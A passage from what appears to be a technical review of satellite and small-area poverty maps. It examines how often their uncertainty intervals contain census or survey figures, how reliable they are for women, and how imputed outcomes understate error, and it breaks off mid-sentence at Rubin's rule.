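Pettersson and colleagues examined the intervals as well as the estimates from the model of about 70,000 African neighbourhoods. The model estimates any percentile of a neighbourhood's likely asset score, so its 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval. The researchers divided the neighbourhoods into five sets, trained the model on three, used the fourth to correct the intervals and tested them on the fifth, then rotated the roles. They kept neighbourhoods in different sets more than 9.5 km apart so that no test image overlapped a training image. This is a stricter test than a random split, although training and test neighbourhoods still came from the same countries.

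Before correction, the 90% intervals contained the surveyed score in 79.5% of the test neighbourhoods. They missed about twice as often as they should have, though Pettersson and colleagues describe the coverage as close to the target. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals needed to be about 30% wider. Conformal correction, which widened every interval by the same number of points, raised coverage to 90.0%.

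The corrected intervals have a median width of 28.7 points. An interval that wide around the average score contains 40% of the surveyed neighbourhoods. The widths differ by region but have no clear relation to wealth. They are large in most of North Africa, which is relatively rich, but not in Egypt.

The 90% figure is an average across all places, and Pettersson and colleagues leave guarantees for subgroups to future work. If the original intervals contained the true value less often in the poorest villages than elsewhere, widening every interval by the same number of points would probably still leave coverage lower in those villages.

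It is hard to guess how large such a gap would be. Because predictions are pulled towards the average, the intervals will probably miss many of the poorest villages, whose true scores will fall below the lower end. But the index cannot go below zero, so scores in very poor areas may be bunched together and easier to predict. A model that estimates percentiles can also make intervals wider in some places than in others, which a constant-width method cannot. Coverage here is measured against the survey's average for each cluster, which contains sampling error, so intervals that contain 90% of these averages probably contain the true averages slightly more often.

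The map that Pettersson and colleagues published differs even more from what they tested. It covers every square with at least 20 inhabitants in 2021, and its intervals combine the results of five models. The corrections came from clusters that the DHS surveyed between about 1990 and 2020, whose recorded locations the programme had shifted. They therefore state that the coverage of the map's intervals "has not been established" and call the interval widths descriptive. This means the reliability of the intervals has not been measured for villages far from any surveyed cluster.

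### What other large maps publish

Estimates from other satellite maps are unlikely to be more certain. Pettersson and colleagues list eight earlier models of DHS asset wealth with R-squared values from 0.56 to 0.76, including 0.69 for a model Zheng and colleagues published in 2025. If error grows with the unexplained variation, the median 90% interval on the same data would be about 33 points wide at an R-squared of 0.67 and 38 points wide at 0.56. These widths are only a rough guide because the studies used different data. Pettersson and colleagues say the earlier work focused on the accuracy of single estimates, which may understate the remaining uncertainty.

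Meta's *Relative Wealth Index*, which has an R-squared of 0.56 in that list, covers nearly 100 countries and is probably the easiest of these maps to obtain. It includes a confidence interval for every small square, which is more than most maps offer, but a user still needs to know how often these intervals contain the true value, and whether they do so equally often in villages and towns. The scores also rank people only against others in the same country, so a programme cannot use even a reliable interval to work out how many people in a square live below a poverty line.

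*Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues, 2026) maps an index of income, education and health for 61,530 municipalities and a global grid of squares about 10 km wide. The researchers trained their model on provinces and used it to estimate differences within them. Its predictions explain 96% of the variation between provinces worldwide, but much of that comes from the official national averages built into the predictions. Without those averages, the model explains 52% of the variation between provinces of the same country.

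Accuracy falls further at finer scales. Sherman and colleagues applied the same method to the asset index and checked it against 51,996 DHS clusters in 85 countries. The estimates explained 67% of the variation across all clusters, 56% within countries and 36% within provinces. Within provinces, the typical error is therefore only about 20% smaller than if every cluster were given its province's average. They also checked estimates of the development index itself against census-based figures in three countries. The model explained 53% of the variation between municipalities within provinces in Indonesia, 29% in Mexico and 20% in Brazil. The Mexican and Brazilian census figures date from 2010, nine years before the images, which may account for part of the difference.

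These figures measure accuracy, like most published results on satellite maps. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, calls for comparing the models it covers by their biases and by the local differences they can detect, as well as by predictive performance. Neither of the two most detailed studies reports interval coverage by group. Aiken and colleagues produced no intervals, and Pettersson and colleagues report coverage only for all neighbourhoods together.

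Much of the missing evidence would take little work to produce. The DHS records whether each cluster is urban or rural, and Pettersson and colleagues already have a surveyed score and a corrected interval for 67,829 neighbourhoods. They could tabulate coverage separately for villages, towns, each country and the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods. For a group of 5,000 neighbourhoods, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more if misses are concentrated in the same districts. The table would include only surveyed places, and coverage could be worse in villages that surveys skip.

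## How often do small-area intervals contain the census figure?

In the main tests that draw artificial surveys from census records, nominal 95% intervals have mostly contained the census figure in 75% to 90% of areas. In these tests, researchers choose households from the records as a real survey would, run a small-area model on that sample, and check each interval against the census figure for everyone in the area, which is the nearest thing to a true figure. They can repeat the test with new samples to see whether a result was typical.

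### Surveys drawn from seven censuses

Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025) ran the largest such test, in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, using census records from Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Vietnam. In each country they drew 100 samples that copied the design of a real household survey, first choosing what they call subareas, which are roughly groups of villages, and then households within them. The estimates are for the larger areas that contain the subareas, such as communes in Madagascar or districts in Tanzania. The number of areas ranges from 169 in Tanzania to 1,515 in Madagascar.

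The main outcome was average wealth on an asset index, which the researchers could calculate for every household in the census. They also tested poverty rates in Malawi and Tanzania. Neither census records consumption, so they predicted it from each household's assets, which means the "true" poverty rates depend partly on a model. The small-area estimates used several hundred predictors from satellites and maps, including land cover, pollution and distance to cities.

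They compared the empirical best predictor, the standard household-survey method that the World Bank recommends, with three machine-learning methods. Cubist divides places into groups by their characteristics and fits a linear equation to each group. XGBoost is a popular version of gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted regression forests work similarly but add a whole collection of trees at each step. They use one part of the data to build each tree and another part to make its predictions.

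### How the empirical best predictor works

The predictor starts from the same kind of equation as the household-level model described earlier, but here each observation is a subarea:

y_sa = x_sa′β + u_a + e_sa

Here y_sa is the average wealth of subarea s in area a, x_sa contains its satellite and map indicators, u_a is the area effect, and e_sa is the residual. The method has five steps.

1. The analyst uses lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, to choose which indicators to keep.
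2. The analyst fits the equation to the sampled subareas, which gives β and the variances of the two error terms, σ_u² and σ_e².
3. For each area with survey data, the software averages the gaps between the survey figures and the regression predictions. It multiplies this average by γ = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²/n), where n is the number of observations in the area. The result is the estimated area effect, shrunk towards zero when there are few observations. An area with no observations gets an effect of zero.
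4. The software predicts wealth for every subarea in the country, adds the area effect and averages the results to the area level, with population as the weight.
5. A parametric bootstrap, the procedure described earlier that generates artificial populations from the fitted model, gives an expected squared error for each area. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its square root.

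Under the model, the variance of the area effect that remains after step 3 is σ_u²(1 − γ) in a sampled area and σ_u² in a non-sampled one. The intervals can therefore be wider in areas without interviews, an advantage over the method that Merfeld and colleagues used for machine learning.

### How the two-stage residual bootstrap works

Machine-learning models do not produce a variance for each area, so Merfeld and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the residuals, the gaps between the models' predictions and the survey's own figures.

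1. They train the model on the sampled subareas and predict the outcome for every subarea in the country.
2. They calculate a residual for every sampled subarea.
3. They average predictions and survey figures to the area level and calculate a residual for every sampled area.
4. For each subarea, sampled or not, they draw one subarea residual at random and add it to the prediction.
5. They average these altered predictions to the area level, then add a randomly drawn area residual.
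6. They repeat steps 4 and 5 1,000 times and take the interval from the percentiles of the results.

The draws follow the survey weights, so a residual from a place that represents many others is drawn more often. The second draw allows for errors shared across a whole area. Tarozzi and Deaton found that the World Bank's older method left these errors out.

Two details could distort the intervals. First, the residuals come from the same subareas that trained the model. Flexible models usually fit their training data more closely than new data, which would make the intervals too narrow, although sampling error in the survey figures has the opposite effect because it enlarges the residuals. Second, the published steps define a residual as the prediction minus the survey figure and then add it to the prediction. If a model's estimates tend to be too high, this moves the interval further up instead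 of down. The sign makes no difference if the errors are spread evenly around zero.

### Coverage in the seven countries

The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the census figure. The second column averages nine cases, seven for wealth and two for poverty.

| Method | All cases | Wealth, sampled areas | Wealth, non-sampled areas | Poverty, sampled areas | Poverty, non-sampled areas |
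|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical best predictor | 78.4% | 73.8% | 80.3% | 81.8% | 79.9% |
| Cubist | 84.2% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| XGBoost | 86.7% | 88.4% | 83.3% | 89.1% | 77.7% |
| Boosted regression forests | 88.5% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 84.0% |

Merfeld and colleagues say their bootstrap slightly underestimates uncertainty, but XGBoost's intervals missed the census figure in 13% of cases instead of 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, XGBoost's intervals needed to be about 30% wider, and those of the empirical best predictor about 58% wider. Boosted forests had the best coverage mainly because their intervals were the widest. Their estimates were less accurate than those of XGBoost or Cubist, and larger residuals produce wider intervals.

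An auditor should check which interval the researchers used. For the empirical best predictor, they define the width as 3.92 standard errors, which is a 95% interval. For the machine-learning methods, they define it as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the bootstrap results, which is a 90% interval, although they label the coverage figures as 95%. If they also calculated coverage from those percentiles, the target is 90% and XGBoost fell short by only about three points.

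The same question affects the claim that XGBoost gives narrower intervals as well as better coverage. Its intervals averaged 0.84 in width, against 0.92 for the empirical best predictor. If 0.84 is the width of a 90% interval, the matching 95% interval would be about 1.00, wider than the predictor's. The definition may be a slip in the manuscript, in which case the coverage figures and the width comparison stand.

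The manuscript also reports coverage inconsistently in two places. XGBoost's wealth coverage in sampled areas is 91.8% in the text but 88.4% in the table, which matches the average of the seven country figures. The main coverage table seems to list five of the seven countries in the wrong order, since it shows 39% for Malawi where the text gives that figure for Tanzania. Reordering the names makes the table agree with the separate results for sampled and non-sampled areas and does not change the averages.

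With the names reordered, coverage is worst for wealth in Tanzania under every method except XGBoost, for which Malawi is about equally bad. The empirical best predictor's intervals contained the Tanzanian census figures only 39% of the time, although its estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with them. Its average error was 0.41 on the index, but its intervals extended an average of only 0.35 on either side of the estimate. Most of the estimates were too low, so the intervals were centred in the wrong place as well as too narrow. Merfeld and colleagues are cautious about the Tanzanian results because the census dates from 2012 and some of the satellite data from 2019, but agencies often have to combine data from different years.

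Adding predictors did little to improve coverage. When the researchers added a large set of image features and let all predictors interact with how urban a place is, XGBoost's coverage for wealth rose from 87.2% to 88.0%, while its intervals became about 16% wider. Coverage for the empirical best predictor fell by three percentage points.

### Why the bootstrap misses errors in non-sampled areas

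XGBoost's wealth coverage fell from 88% in sampled areas to 83% in non-sampled ones, and its poverty coverage fell from 89% to 78%. If the errors follow a bell curve, these drops imply that errors in non-sampled areas were about 14% larger for wealth and 32% larger for poverty, relative to the width of the interval.

The residual bootstrap gives sampled and non-sampled areas intervals of about the same width because it draws every residual from sampled areas. A non-sampled area has no survey figure to compare with the model's prediction, so the model's error there never enters the pool of residuals. Survey weights help only if the pool includes enough places like the missing ones, and it has few small, rural places.

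Merfeld and colleagues could separate the effect of having no interviews from the effect of being a different kind of place, because the same area appeared in some of the 100 samples and not in others. For poverty, XGBoost's average error was 4.2 percentage points smaller in sampled areas than in non-sampled ones, but the difference was 1.2 points when each area was compared only with itself. For wealth, the same comparison reduced the difference from 0.024 to 0.010 on the index. Most of the gap therefore arose because surveys tend to miss areas that are harder to estimate. A few interviews in one of these areas would improve its own estimate a little, but interviews across many of them would improve the model more.

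The gap varied by country. In Sri Lanka, XGBoost's wealth coverage fell from 89% in sampled areas to 76% in non-sampled areas, while in Madagascar it fell by only one point. In Mozambique, coverage was higher in non-sampled areas (93%) than in sampled ones (90%). Mozambique's richest areas are large and urban, so samples usually include them. These areas are few and unlike the rest of the country, and the models predicted them badly.

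The empirical best predictor shows the opposite pattern for wealth, with coverage of 74% in sampled areas and 80% in non-sampled ones. Coverage is lower in sampled areas because the model narrows its intervals there by more than the survey data justify. An auditor who checked only non-sampled areas would miss this fault.

### Errors in the poorest and richest areas

Predictions were most accurate for areas of middling wealth, where the training data included many similar places. In most countries the models overestimated the wealth of the poorest areas and underestimated that of the richest. Boosted forests were especially inaccurate at the extremes in Burkina Faso, Malawi, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. The empirical best predictor had large errors for the richest areas of Madagascar and Mozambique.

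XGBoost had the smallest errors on average, but in many of the countries the empirical best predictor was more accurate than several of the machine-learning methods for the poorest areas. An agency that works only in such areas could choose the wrong method by comparing average errors. Merfeld and colleagues suggest that surveys could deliberately include more places from both ends of the poverty range.

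They report how errors vary with wealth but not how coverage does. For the machine-learning methods, coverage is probably lowest in the richest and poorest areas, because the bootstrap draws from one pool of residuals regardless of an area's wealth.

### Why an earlier draft found 94% to 97%

In a draft with the same title, Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) reported much better coverage in Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique and Sri Lanka. Coverage for wealth averaged 95.0% with the empirical best predictor, 96.6% with Cubist, 94.0% with XGBoost and 96.8% with boosted forests. They concluded that the bootstrap was reliable.

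Coverage still falls when the three countries added later are excluded. In the 2025 results, with the country names reordered as above, coverage in the original four averages 79% for the empirical best predictor, 88% for Cubist, 87% for XGBoost and 90% for boosted forests. Much of the fall comes from Malawi, where XGBoost's coverage for wealth is now 73%. In the draft, it was at least 89% in every country.

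The draft fitted the empirical best predictor to households, and the later version fits it to subareas. The later version also uses several hundred predictors instead of about 130, and its bootstrap now accounts for survey weights. The change in bootstrap cannot fully explain the drop in coverage, because coverage fell most for the empirical best predictor, which does not use the residual bootstrap.

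The estimates also became less accurate. In the original four countries, XGBoost's average squared error rose from 0.072 to 0.127, so a typical error grew by about a third, while its intervals became 11% narrower. These comparisons assume that the wealth index is on the same scale in both versions. Larger errors and narrower intervals both lower coverage. So much changed between the two versions that we can't tell which change mattered most, but the comparison does show that a set of reasonable choices can move coverage by ten points or more.

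The draft already gave reason for caution, since XGBoost's coverage for wealth in Malawi's non-sampled areas was only 83%, even though the average looked right. Readers should also check which version a citation refers to, because two listings of the 2023 working paper have the same paper number and original March 2023 date but different abstracts. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, has the seven-country abstract with its more cautious conclusion, while the World Bank's own listing has the earlier abstract.

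### Sri Lanka and Tanzania

Masaki, Newhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Small Area Estimation of Non-Monetary Poverty with Geospatial Data*, used the 2012 censuses of Sri Lanka and Tanzania. In each place that the country's budget survey had visited, they drew as many households from the census as the survey had sampled. They counted a household as poor if it ranked in the bottom 4% on an index of assets and other characteristics in Sri Lanka, or the bottom 20% in Tanzania. They then estimated poverty rates for 331 Sri Lankan subdistricts and 159 Tanzanian districts from satellite data, using an empirical best predictor fitted at the household level.

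Nominal 95% intervals contained the census poverty rate in 84.3% of the Sri Lankan subdistricts and 74.8% of the Tanzanian districts. The Tanzanian survey reached every district, so missing areas cannot explain the shortfall there. To raise coverage to 95%, the researchers had to multiply the model's expected squared errors by 2.37 in Sri Lanka and 3.61 in Tanzania, which makes the intervals 54% and 90% wider.

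In Tanzania, the Fay-Herriot model, which uses one direct estimate per area, was about as accurate as the empirical best predictor, with a typical error of 5.2 percentage points against 5.3. But the reported errors were about 6.0 points for Fay-Herriot and 3.3 for the predictor, so an official who compared only the published margins of error would have thought the predictor nearly twice as precise. Fay-Herriot intervals contained the truth in 91.8% of districts.

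Masaki and colleagues give three reasons for the narrow intervals. The model treats its estimated variances as exact, ignores survey weights when it fits the equation, and assumes that interviews in the same area are independent. The Tanzanian figures show how much the last assumption can matter. The area effect had a variance of 0.024, the household error had a variance of 0.682, and the average district had 59 interviews, so the formula for γ gives the survey data a weight of about 0.67. But those 59 households lived in only about five villages. If they carried as much information as 20 independent households, the weight should be about 0.41 and the remaining variance nearly twice as large.

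Coverage also depended on the software. In Tanzania, another package with a similar parametric bootstrap gave coverage of 64%, while an older version of that package, with a different kind of bootstrap, gave 93%. Masaki and colleagues attribute the 93% to two mistakes that cancelled out. The older bootstrap overstated the error by letting the mix of sampled places vary between repetitions, and understated it by ignoring the correlation between interviews in an area. A method can therefore reach coverage near 95% in one test without measuring uncertainty correctly.

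A method can pass a test on data generated from its own assumptions and still be badly overconfident about real households, as two simulations in the same paper show. In the first, the researchers generated 100 artificial populations that obeyed the model's assumptions, and 96.4% of the intervals contained the true value. In the second, they drew 250 samples from census records for three regions of north-eastern Tanzania, and coverage fell to 68%. The households' wealth did not follow the bell curve that the model assumes, especially at the extremes. Before the researchers adjusted the estimates to match regional survey totals, the model's estimate of average poverty was 42.4%, compared with 46.5% in the census.

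### Mexico, Brazil and Burkina Faso

The Mexican and Brazilian censuses ask about labour income, so researchers can check poverty estimates against reported incomes rather than imputed ones. Dang, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty*, compared a wide range of methods using five census rounds from the two countries. They found only minor differences in accuracy between models that use household information and those that use village information, and no method was best everywhere.

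In their conference draft, Dang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate the estimates were, but not how often the intervals contained the census figure. They drew 100 samples from each census round and compared the estimates with the census by rank correlation and average error. The empirical best predictor with household-level data had an average error of 5.3 percentage points in Mexico and 4.0 in Brazil.

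In one experiment, they drew samples that left out nearly all of the poorest third of villages and neighbourhoods, as might happen if interviewers could not reach them, and did not adjust the survey weights. In Mexico, the rank correlation between direct estimates and the census fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The correlation for the empirical best predictor fell only from 0.956 to 0.952, because it used census information about the missing places. A model that had only municipal averages reached only 0.80. The experiment suggests that detailed local data can keep the ranking of municipalities accurate when the survey is biased, but intervals could still miss the census figures if the estimates were all too low.

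In the same draft, Dang and colleagues measured how much variances of zero worsen Fay-Herriot estimates. Analysts can smooth the raw variances, but the available software does not do so automatically. In the smallest samples, the model's average error with raw variances ranged from 11.5 percentage points for Mexico in 2015 to 23.7 for Brazil in 2010. With smoothed variances, the average error in Mexico's smallest samples was 7.4 points.

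*Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries* (Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues, 2024) uses current satellite and map data to estimate poverty in countries without a recent census, which is a harder setting. In Burkina Faso, estimates from a household-level model with satellite predictors had a correlation with the benchmark 11 points higher than those from an area-level model without smoothed variances. However, the benchmark was a set of estimates from another empirical best predictor, so it shares some of the assumptions under test. Agreement with it does not show how often an interval contains a district's actual poverty rate.

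## What can these models say about women?

Satellite and small-area models can map outcomes that surveys record for each person, such as literacy, and some of these maps are fairly accurate for women. The models cannot show whether a woman is poorer than her husband, because the usual poverty measures give everyone in a household the same figure. No published test appears to have checked whether the models' intervals are as reliable for women as for men.

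### One figure for the whole household

An auditor can compare a map's rural intervals with survey scores from villages, because villages and towns are different places with different scores. Women live in the same places as men, and usually in the same houses, so satellite images cannot be used to distinguish women's poverty from men's. Poverty surveys rarely distinguish them either, because interviewers record assets and most consumption for the whole household, and statisticians then give each member the household's asset score or an equal share of its consumption.

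Suppose a household of four consumes $13.20 a day, or $3.30 per person, which is above the international poverty line of $3.00. If the husband consumes $4.80 and his wife and two children $2.80 each, three of the four live below the line, but the survey counts nobody as poor.

Calculating coverage separately for women and men does not help. A husband and wife have the same recorded consumption and the same interval, so it contains the "true" value for both or for neither. Coverage can differ by sex only to the extent that women and men live in different households, for example where many men have moved to the cities for work. Coverage of 90% for both sexes would show that the intervals work for households, but not how households share what they have.

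Surveys measure nutrition for each person, so it provides a partial check on household figures. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle reported in 2019 that roughly three quarters of underweight women in sub-Saharan Africa live outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half live outside the poorest two fifths. If being underweight were unrelated to household wealth, the shares would be 80% and 60%. A programme that identified the poorest fifth of households perfectly would still reach only about a quarter of underweight women. Weight is an imperfect sign of poverty because illness also makes people thin, and errors in the wealth data weaken any measured relation between wealth and weight. Even so, the result suggests that household figures miss many deprived women.

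Surveys record who heads each household, so analysts often compare female-headed households with male-headed ones. This leaves out the many women who live in households headed by men. It also puts a widow with no income in the same category as a woman whose husband sends money home from the city. Female-headed households are often smaller, so the comparison can change with how an analyst adjusts for the savings of living together. Annamaria Milazzo and Dominique van de Walle found in 2017 that poverty in Africa had generally fallen faster among female-headed households, but that trend doesn't show whether wives in other households became better off. An auditor can usefully calculate coverage for female-headed households, but the result may not hold for women in general.

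### Literacy, stunting and contraception

Bosco, Alegana and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the high-resolution mapping of gender-disaggregated development indicators*, mapped outcomes measured for individuals. They used DHS data from Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania and Bangladesh on literacy at ages 15 to 49, stunting (low height for age) in children under five, and women's use of modern contraception. They calculated rates by sex in every surveyed cluster, then fitted separate models for each sex using predictors such as distance to roads, rainfall and night-time light. This produced 16 maps with 1 km grid squares.

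The predictors describe places, so the difference between a map for women and a map for men depends only on location and those predictors. Two neighbouring villages with similar roads and vegetation will get nearly the same estimated literacy gap, even if only one sends its girls to school.

The researchers tested the maps on held-out clusters, which made up 20% of the data in Nigeria and 30% elsewhere. The table gives the best model's results for each outcome that has figures for both sexes. The typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

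| Outcome and country | Variation explained, women or girls | Variation explained, men or boys | Typical error, women or girls | Typical error, men or boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Nigeria | 74% | 57% | 18 | 20 |
| Literacy, Kenya | 75% | 32% | 13 | 14 |
| Literacy, Tanzania | 42% | 10% | 15 | 21 |
| Literacy, Bangladesh | 27% | 11% | 15 | 24 |
| Stunting, Nigeria | 61% | 60% | 14 | 15 |
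| Stunting, Kenya | 4% | 2% | 23 | 25 |
| Stunting, Bangladesh | 4% | 2% | 25 | 22 |

For contraception, the maps explained 58% of the variation in Nigeria and 35% in Tanzania. The Bangladeshi figure for women's literacy leaves out never-married women, whose schooling may well differ.

Explained variance exaggerates how much better the literacy maps are for women than for men. In Kenya, women's literacy varied more between clusters than men's, with a standard deviation of about 25 points against 17, but the typical errors were almost equal. If men's literacy had varied as much as women's and the errors had stayed the same, the model would have explained 68% of the variation among men instead of 32%.

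In Tanzania and Bangladesh, the errors were clearly larger for men, probably in part because DHS teams usually interview men in only some of the sampled households. If a cluster's literacy rate comes from five men and the true rate is 80%, sampling alone produces a typical error of 18 points, close to the 21-point error for men in Tanzania. For literacy, men may therefore be the more thinly sampled sex, and some of the apparent error in the maps for men is noise in the test data.

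Sampling noise cannot explain the failure on stunting. With seven girls measured per cluster and a stunting rate of 35%, a perfect map of Kenya could explain about 40% of the variation between clusters, but the actual map explained 4%. The best single predictor of girls' stunting in Kenya, distance to roads, had a correlation of only 0.13 with it. The maps also gave nearly uniform values within cities, so they do little to help find poor urban women.

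### Are the reported errors large enough?

Bosco and colleagues published a standard deviation or similar measure of uncertainty with their maps, and described the uncertainty for Nigeria as low. For women's literacy in Nigeria, the reported standard deviation was below 10 points in more than 73% of squares, but the typical error in the held-out clusters was 18 points. If each cluster's rate came from 25 women, sampling would cause an error of at most 10 points. Independent errors add as squares, so this leaves an error of about 15 points from the map itself.

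A 95% interval built from a standard deviation of 10 points would contain the true rate only about 81% of the time if the real error were 15 points. This is a reason to suspect that the intervals are too narrow, but it is not a measurement of their coverage, because the shifted cluster locations add some error to the test, the surveyed clusters may lie in squares with higher reported uncertainty, and the standard deviation may describe the average rate in a square instead of the rate in one village.

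A programme that wants to know where women lag furthest behind men needs an interval for the gap, which two separate maps do not provide. The variance of the gap is

σ_w² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_wσ_m

where σ_w and σ_m are the standard errors for women and men, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If both standard errors are 8 points, the gap has a standard error of 11.3 points when ρ is zero and 6.2 points when ρ is 0.7. Errors for women and men in the same place probably have a positive correlation, since both models miss the same local conditions. Treating them as independent would then make the interval for the gap too wide. An analyst can estimate ρ by modelling the two outcomes together.

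### Women's work in urban Mexico

A combined rate for women and men can be far from the rate for either group. According to Mexico Business News' *Women Face Persistent Labor Gaps in Mexico*, 45.7% of Mexican women aged 15 and over were in the labour force in 2025, compared with 75.1% of men. Women made up 53.1% of that age group, so the combined rate was about 59%. In a town that matched the national figures, an interval of 54% to 64% would contain the combined rate but not the rate for women or the rate for men.

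Merfeld, Newhouse and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Survey and Geospatial Data Can Significantly Improve Gender-Disaggregated Estimates*, estimated labour force participation and unemployment separately for women and men. They simulated surveys of urban Mexico and added predictors from satellite images and OpenStreetMap. Compared with direct estimates, this reduced the average error at state level by 50% to 62% for participation and by 25% to 52% for unemployment. In municipalities, the average error for participation fell by about half.

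With coverage held constant, the squared error of the municipal participation estimates fell by almost 75%, which corresponds to intervals about half as wide. The gain in precision therefore did not come from making the intervals more optimistic. But two methods can have equal coverage and both fall short of the stated level, so the comparison doesn't establish whether 95% intervals contain the true rate for 95% of municipalities, or whether they do so equally often for women and men.

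The municipal unemployment estimates were unreliable for both sexes. Merfeld and colleagues explain that linear models are poorly suited to unemployment rates because the rates are low. For example, an estimate of 3% with a standard error of 2 points has a symmetric 95% interval that extends below zero.

The problem is worse for women, because the unemployment rate counts only people in the labour force. At the national participation rates, about 46 of every 100 women interviewed count towards the rate, compared with 75 of every 100 men. If unemployment is 3%, one or two of those 46 women would be unemployed. The survey interviewed equal numbers of women and men, but for the same unemployment rate, the sampling error is about 28% larger for women.

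### Fertility and family planning

Fertility is harder to map than poverty. Kim, Lanjouw and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Human Capital Outcomes in Developing Countries*, drew 100 artificial surveys from the census records of each of four countries and tested 23 combinations of country and outcome. They used the empirical best predictor, with software choosing its satellite and map indicators from more than 4,000 candidates. For fertility, the software selected none in 65% of the samples from Madagascar and 81% of those from Malawi.

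Better predictors may not solve this. *Using Geospatial Data for Small Area Estimation* (Newhouse, 2024), a presentation of earlier results, reports that direct estimates of fertility in Malawi had a correlation of 0.27 with the census. Model estimates did no better, with a correlation of 0.25 using satellite data and 0.27 using census predictors. Newhouse puts fertility among the rare events that ordinary surveys measure badly. For labour force participation, the correlation rose from 0.46 for direct estimates to 0.52 with satellite data and 0.55 with census predictors.

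Across the outcomes that Kim and colleagues tested, the model-based intervals for small areas contained the census figure 89.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for direct estimates. For larger regions, coverage was only 71.8%. The presentation does not include the nominal level. If it was 95%, the small-area intervals missed about twice as often as they should have. The researchers recommend discarding samples in which the model finds no useful predictors, and their accuracy results are for the remaining samples. If the coverage figures are too, an auditor can learn little from them about fertility, because most fertility samples would be discarded.

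Family planning has more survey data behind it. *Mapping heterogeneity in family planning indicators in Burkina Faso, Kenya, and Nigeria* (Oh, Cogen and colleagues, 2024) combined 61 surveys to estimate six indicators from 2000 to 2020. The 95% intervals are often wide. In Tarbaj, a sub-county in north-eastern Kenya, an estimated 54.5% of women had an unmet need for modern contraception, with an interval from 33.7% to 75.7%. In Banissa, also in the north-east, an estimated 0.4% of women used contraception, with an interval from 0.0% to 1.9%. The Banissa interval is narrow partly because a rate near zero has little room to vary, so its width is not a sign of plentiful data.

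Some indicators apply to only a small part of the sample. Oh and colleagues define intention to use contraception only for women who need family planning and use no method. In Nigeria this is about 17% of women aged 15 to 49, or roughly four in a cluster of 25. In some surveys, only women who had been married were asked about contraception, and 19 of the 61 surveys lacked questions needed to establish who needs family planning. The researchers adjusted for these differences with further models, so estimates for unmarried women can depend partly on how well an adjustment carries over from other surveys.

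Oh and colleagues checked their models by cross-validation but advise caution about the results, because the held-out surveys have errors of their own and there is no gold standard for small places. They also warn against using the estimates to rank districts. If a new programme suddenly raised contraceptive use, the map might not show the increase unless a survey had interviewed many women nearby.

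*Spatial fusion of DHS and MICS surveys with jittered and geomasked locations* (2024) mapped women's secondary education in Nigeria. It allowed for the shifted locations of DHS clusters, a source of uncertainty that such maps can easily miss, and added a second survey, the UNICEF-supported Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey. The combined model had the best continuous ranked probability score, which rewards predictions that are both close to the outcome and suitably confident. A good score does not guarantee correct coverage, because accurate predictions can make up for intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

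*Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) estimated the share of pregnant women in Kenya who made at least four antenatal visits. The rural effect was −0.453 on the logit scale (95% interval −0.564 to −0.343), so if 70% of urban women made at least four visits, about 60% of rural women would. An area's overall rate depends on the proportion of its women who live in urban areas, which the workflow estimates from population maps of women aged 15 to 49. If the urban and rural rates differ by 10 percentage points, a 10-point error in that proportion shifts the area's rate by one point.

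### A test that nobody seems to have published

None of these studies reports whether intervals contain the true rate equally often for women and men. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) comes close. It estimated COVID-19 infection rates across geographic and demographic subgroups and found that its adjusted intervals had more reliable coverage but were slightly wider. More broadly, Macharia, Fullman and Gayawan (2026), in *Progress and remaining priorities in geospatial analysis of health inequalities*, write that researchers do not often check maps of health inequalities against independent data, and that testing a model on its own source survey shows only internal consistency.

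Testing the models by sex would be fairly easy for labour force participation or schooling, because censuses record these for each person. Researchers could reuse simulated surveys like those of Kim and colleagues, fit the model separately to women and men, and count how often each set of intervals contained the census rate. The same simulations would show whether intervals for the gap between the sexes are accurate, which can't be determined from the separate results for women and men.

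## How reliable are imputed outcomes for small groups?

Imputed outcomes can be accurate for a whole country and still be several points off for a group within it. The usual intervals don't reflect this error because they measure only how much the imputed values vary. With a few dozen true answers from the group, an analyst can correct its average and calculate a sound interval, though it is often many times wider than the usual one.

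### What analysts impute

Survey offices impute missing answers, such as the income a household refuses to report. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) distinguishes this from estimation outside the survey, where the data contain predictors of income but no incomes.

Survey-to-survey imputation is an example of this. The analyst fits a model to a base survey that measured consumption and applies it to a target survey, usually newer or shorter, that did not measure it. *Data Scarcity and Poverty Measurement* (Dang, 2021) lists tracking poverty over time as a common use.

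Some researchers now generate survey answers with a language model, a practice they call silicon sampling. They describe a person in a prompt, for example by age, sex and religion, and ask the model to answer a questionnaire as that person would.

### Imputed values are not observations

Suppose a survey visits 100 households from a small group to measure a score with a standard deviation of 25 points. Only 60 answer, and the survey office gives the other 40 the average of those answers. The 40 identical values lower the standard deviation to 19.4, and the usual formula, applied to all 100 values, gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.8 points. The correct margin, based on the 60 actual answers, is 6.3 points. The published interval would contain the true average only about 76% of the time, even if the households that did not answer were no different from those that did.

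Adding random noise to each imputed value restores the spread. The formula then gives 4.9 points, which is still too narrow because it treats 40 imputed answers as if they came from interviews.

The statistician Donald Rubin's solution, multiple imputation, is to fill the gaps m times. Each round uses new random noise and new model coefficients, drawn from the range that the data allow. The analyst calculates the estimate and its variance in each completed file and combines them by Rubin's rule:

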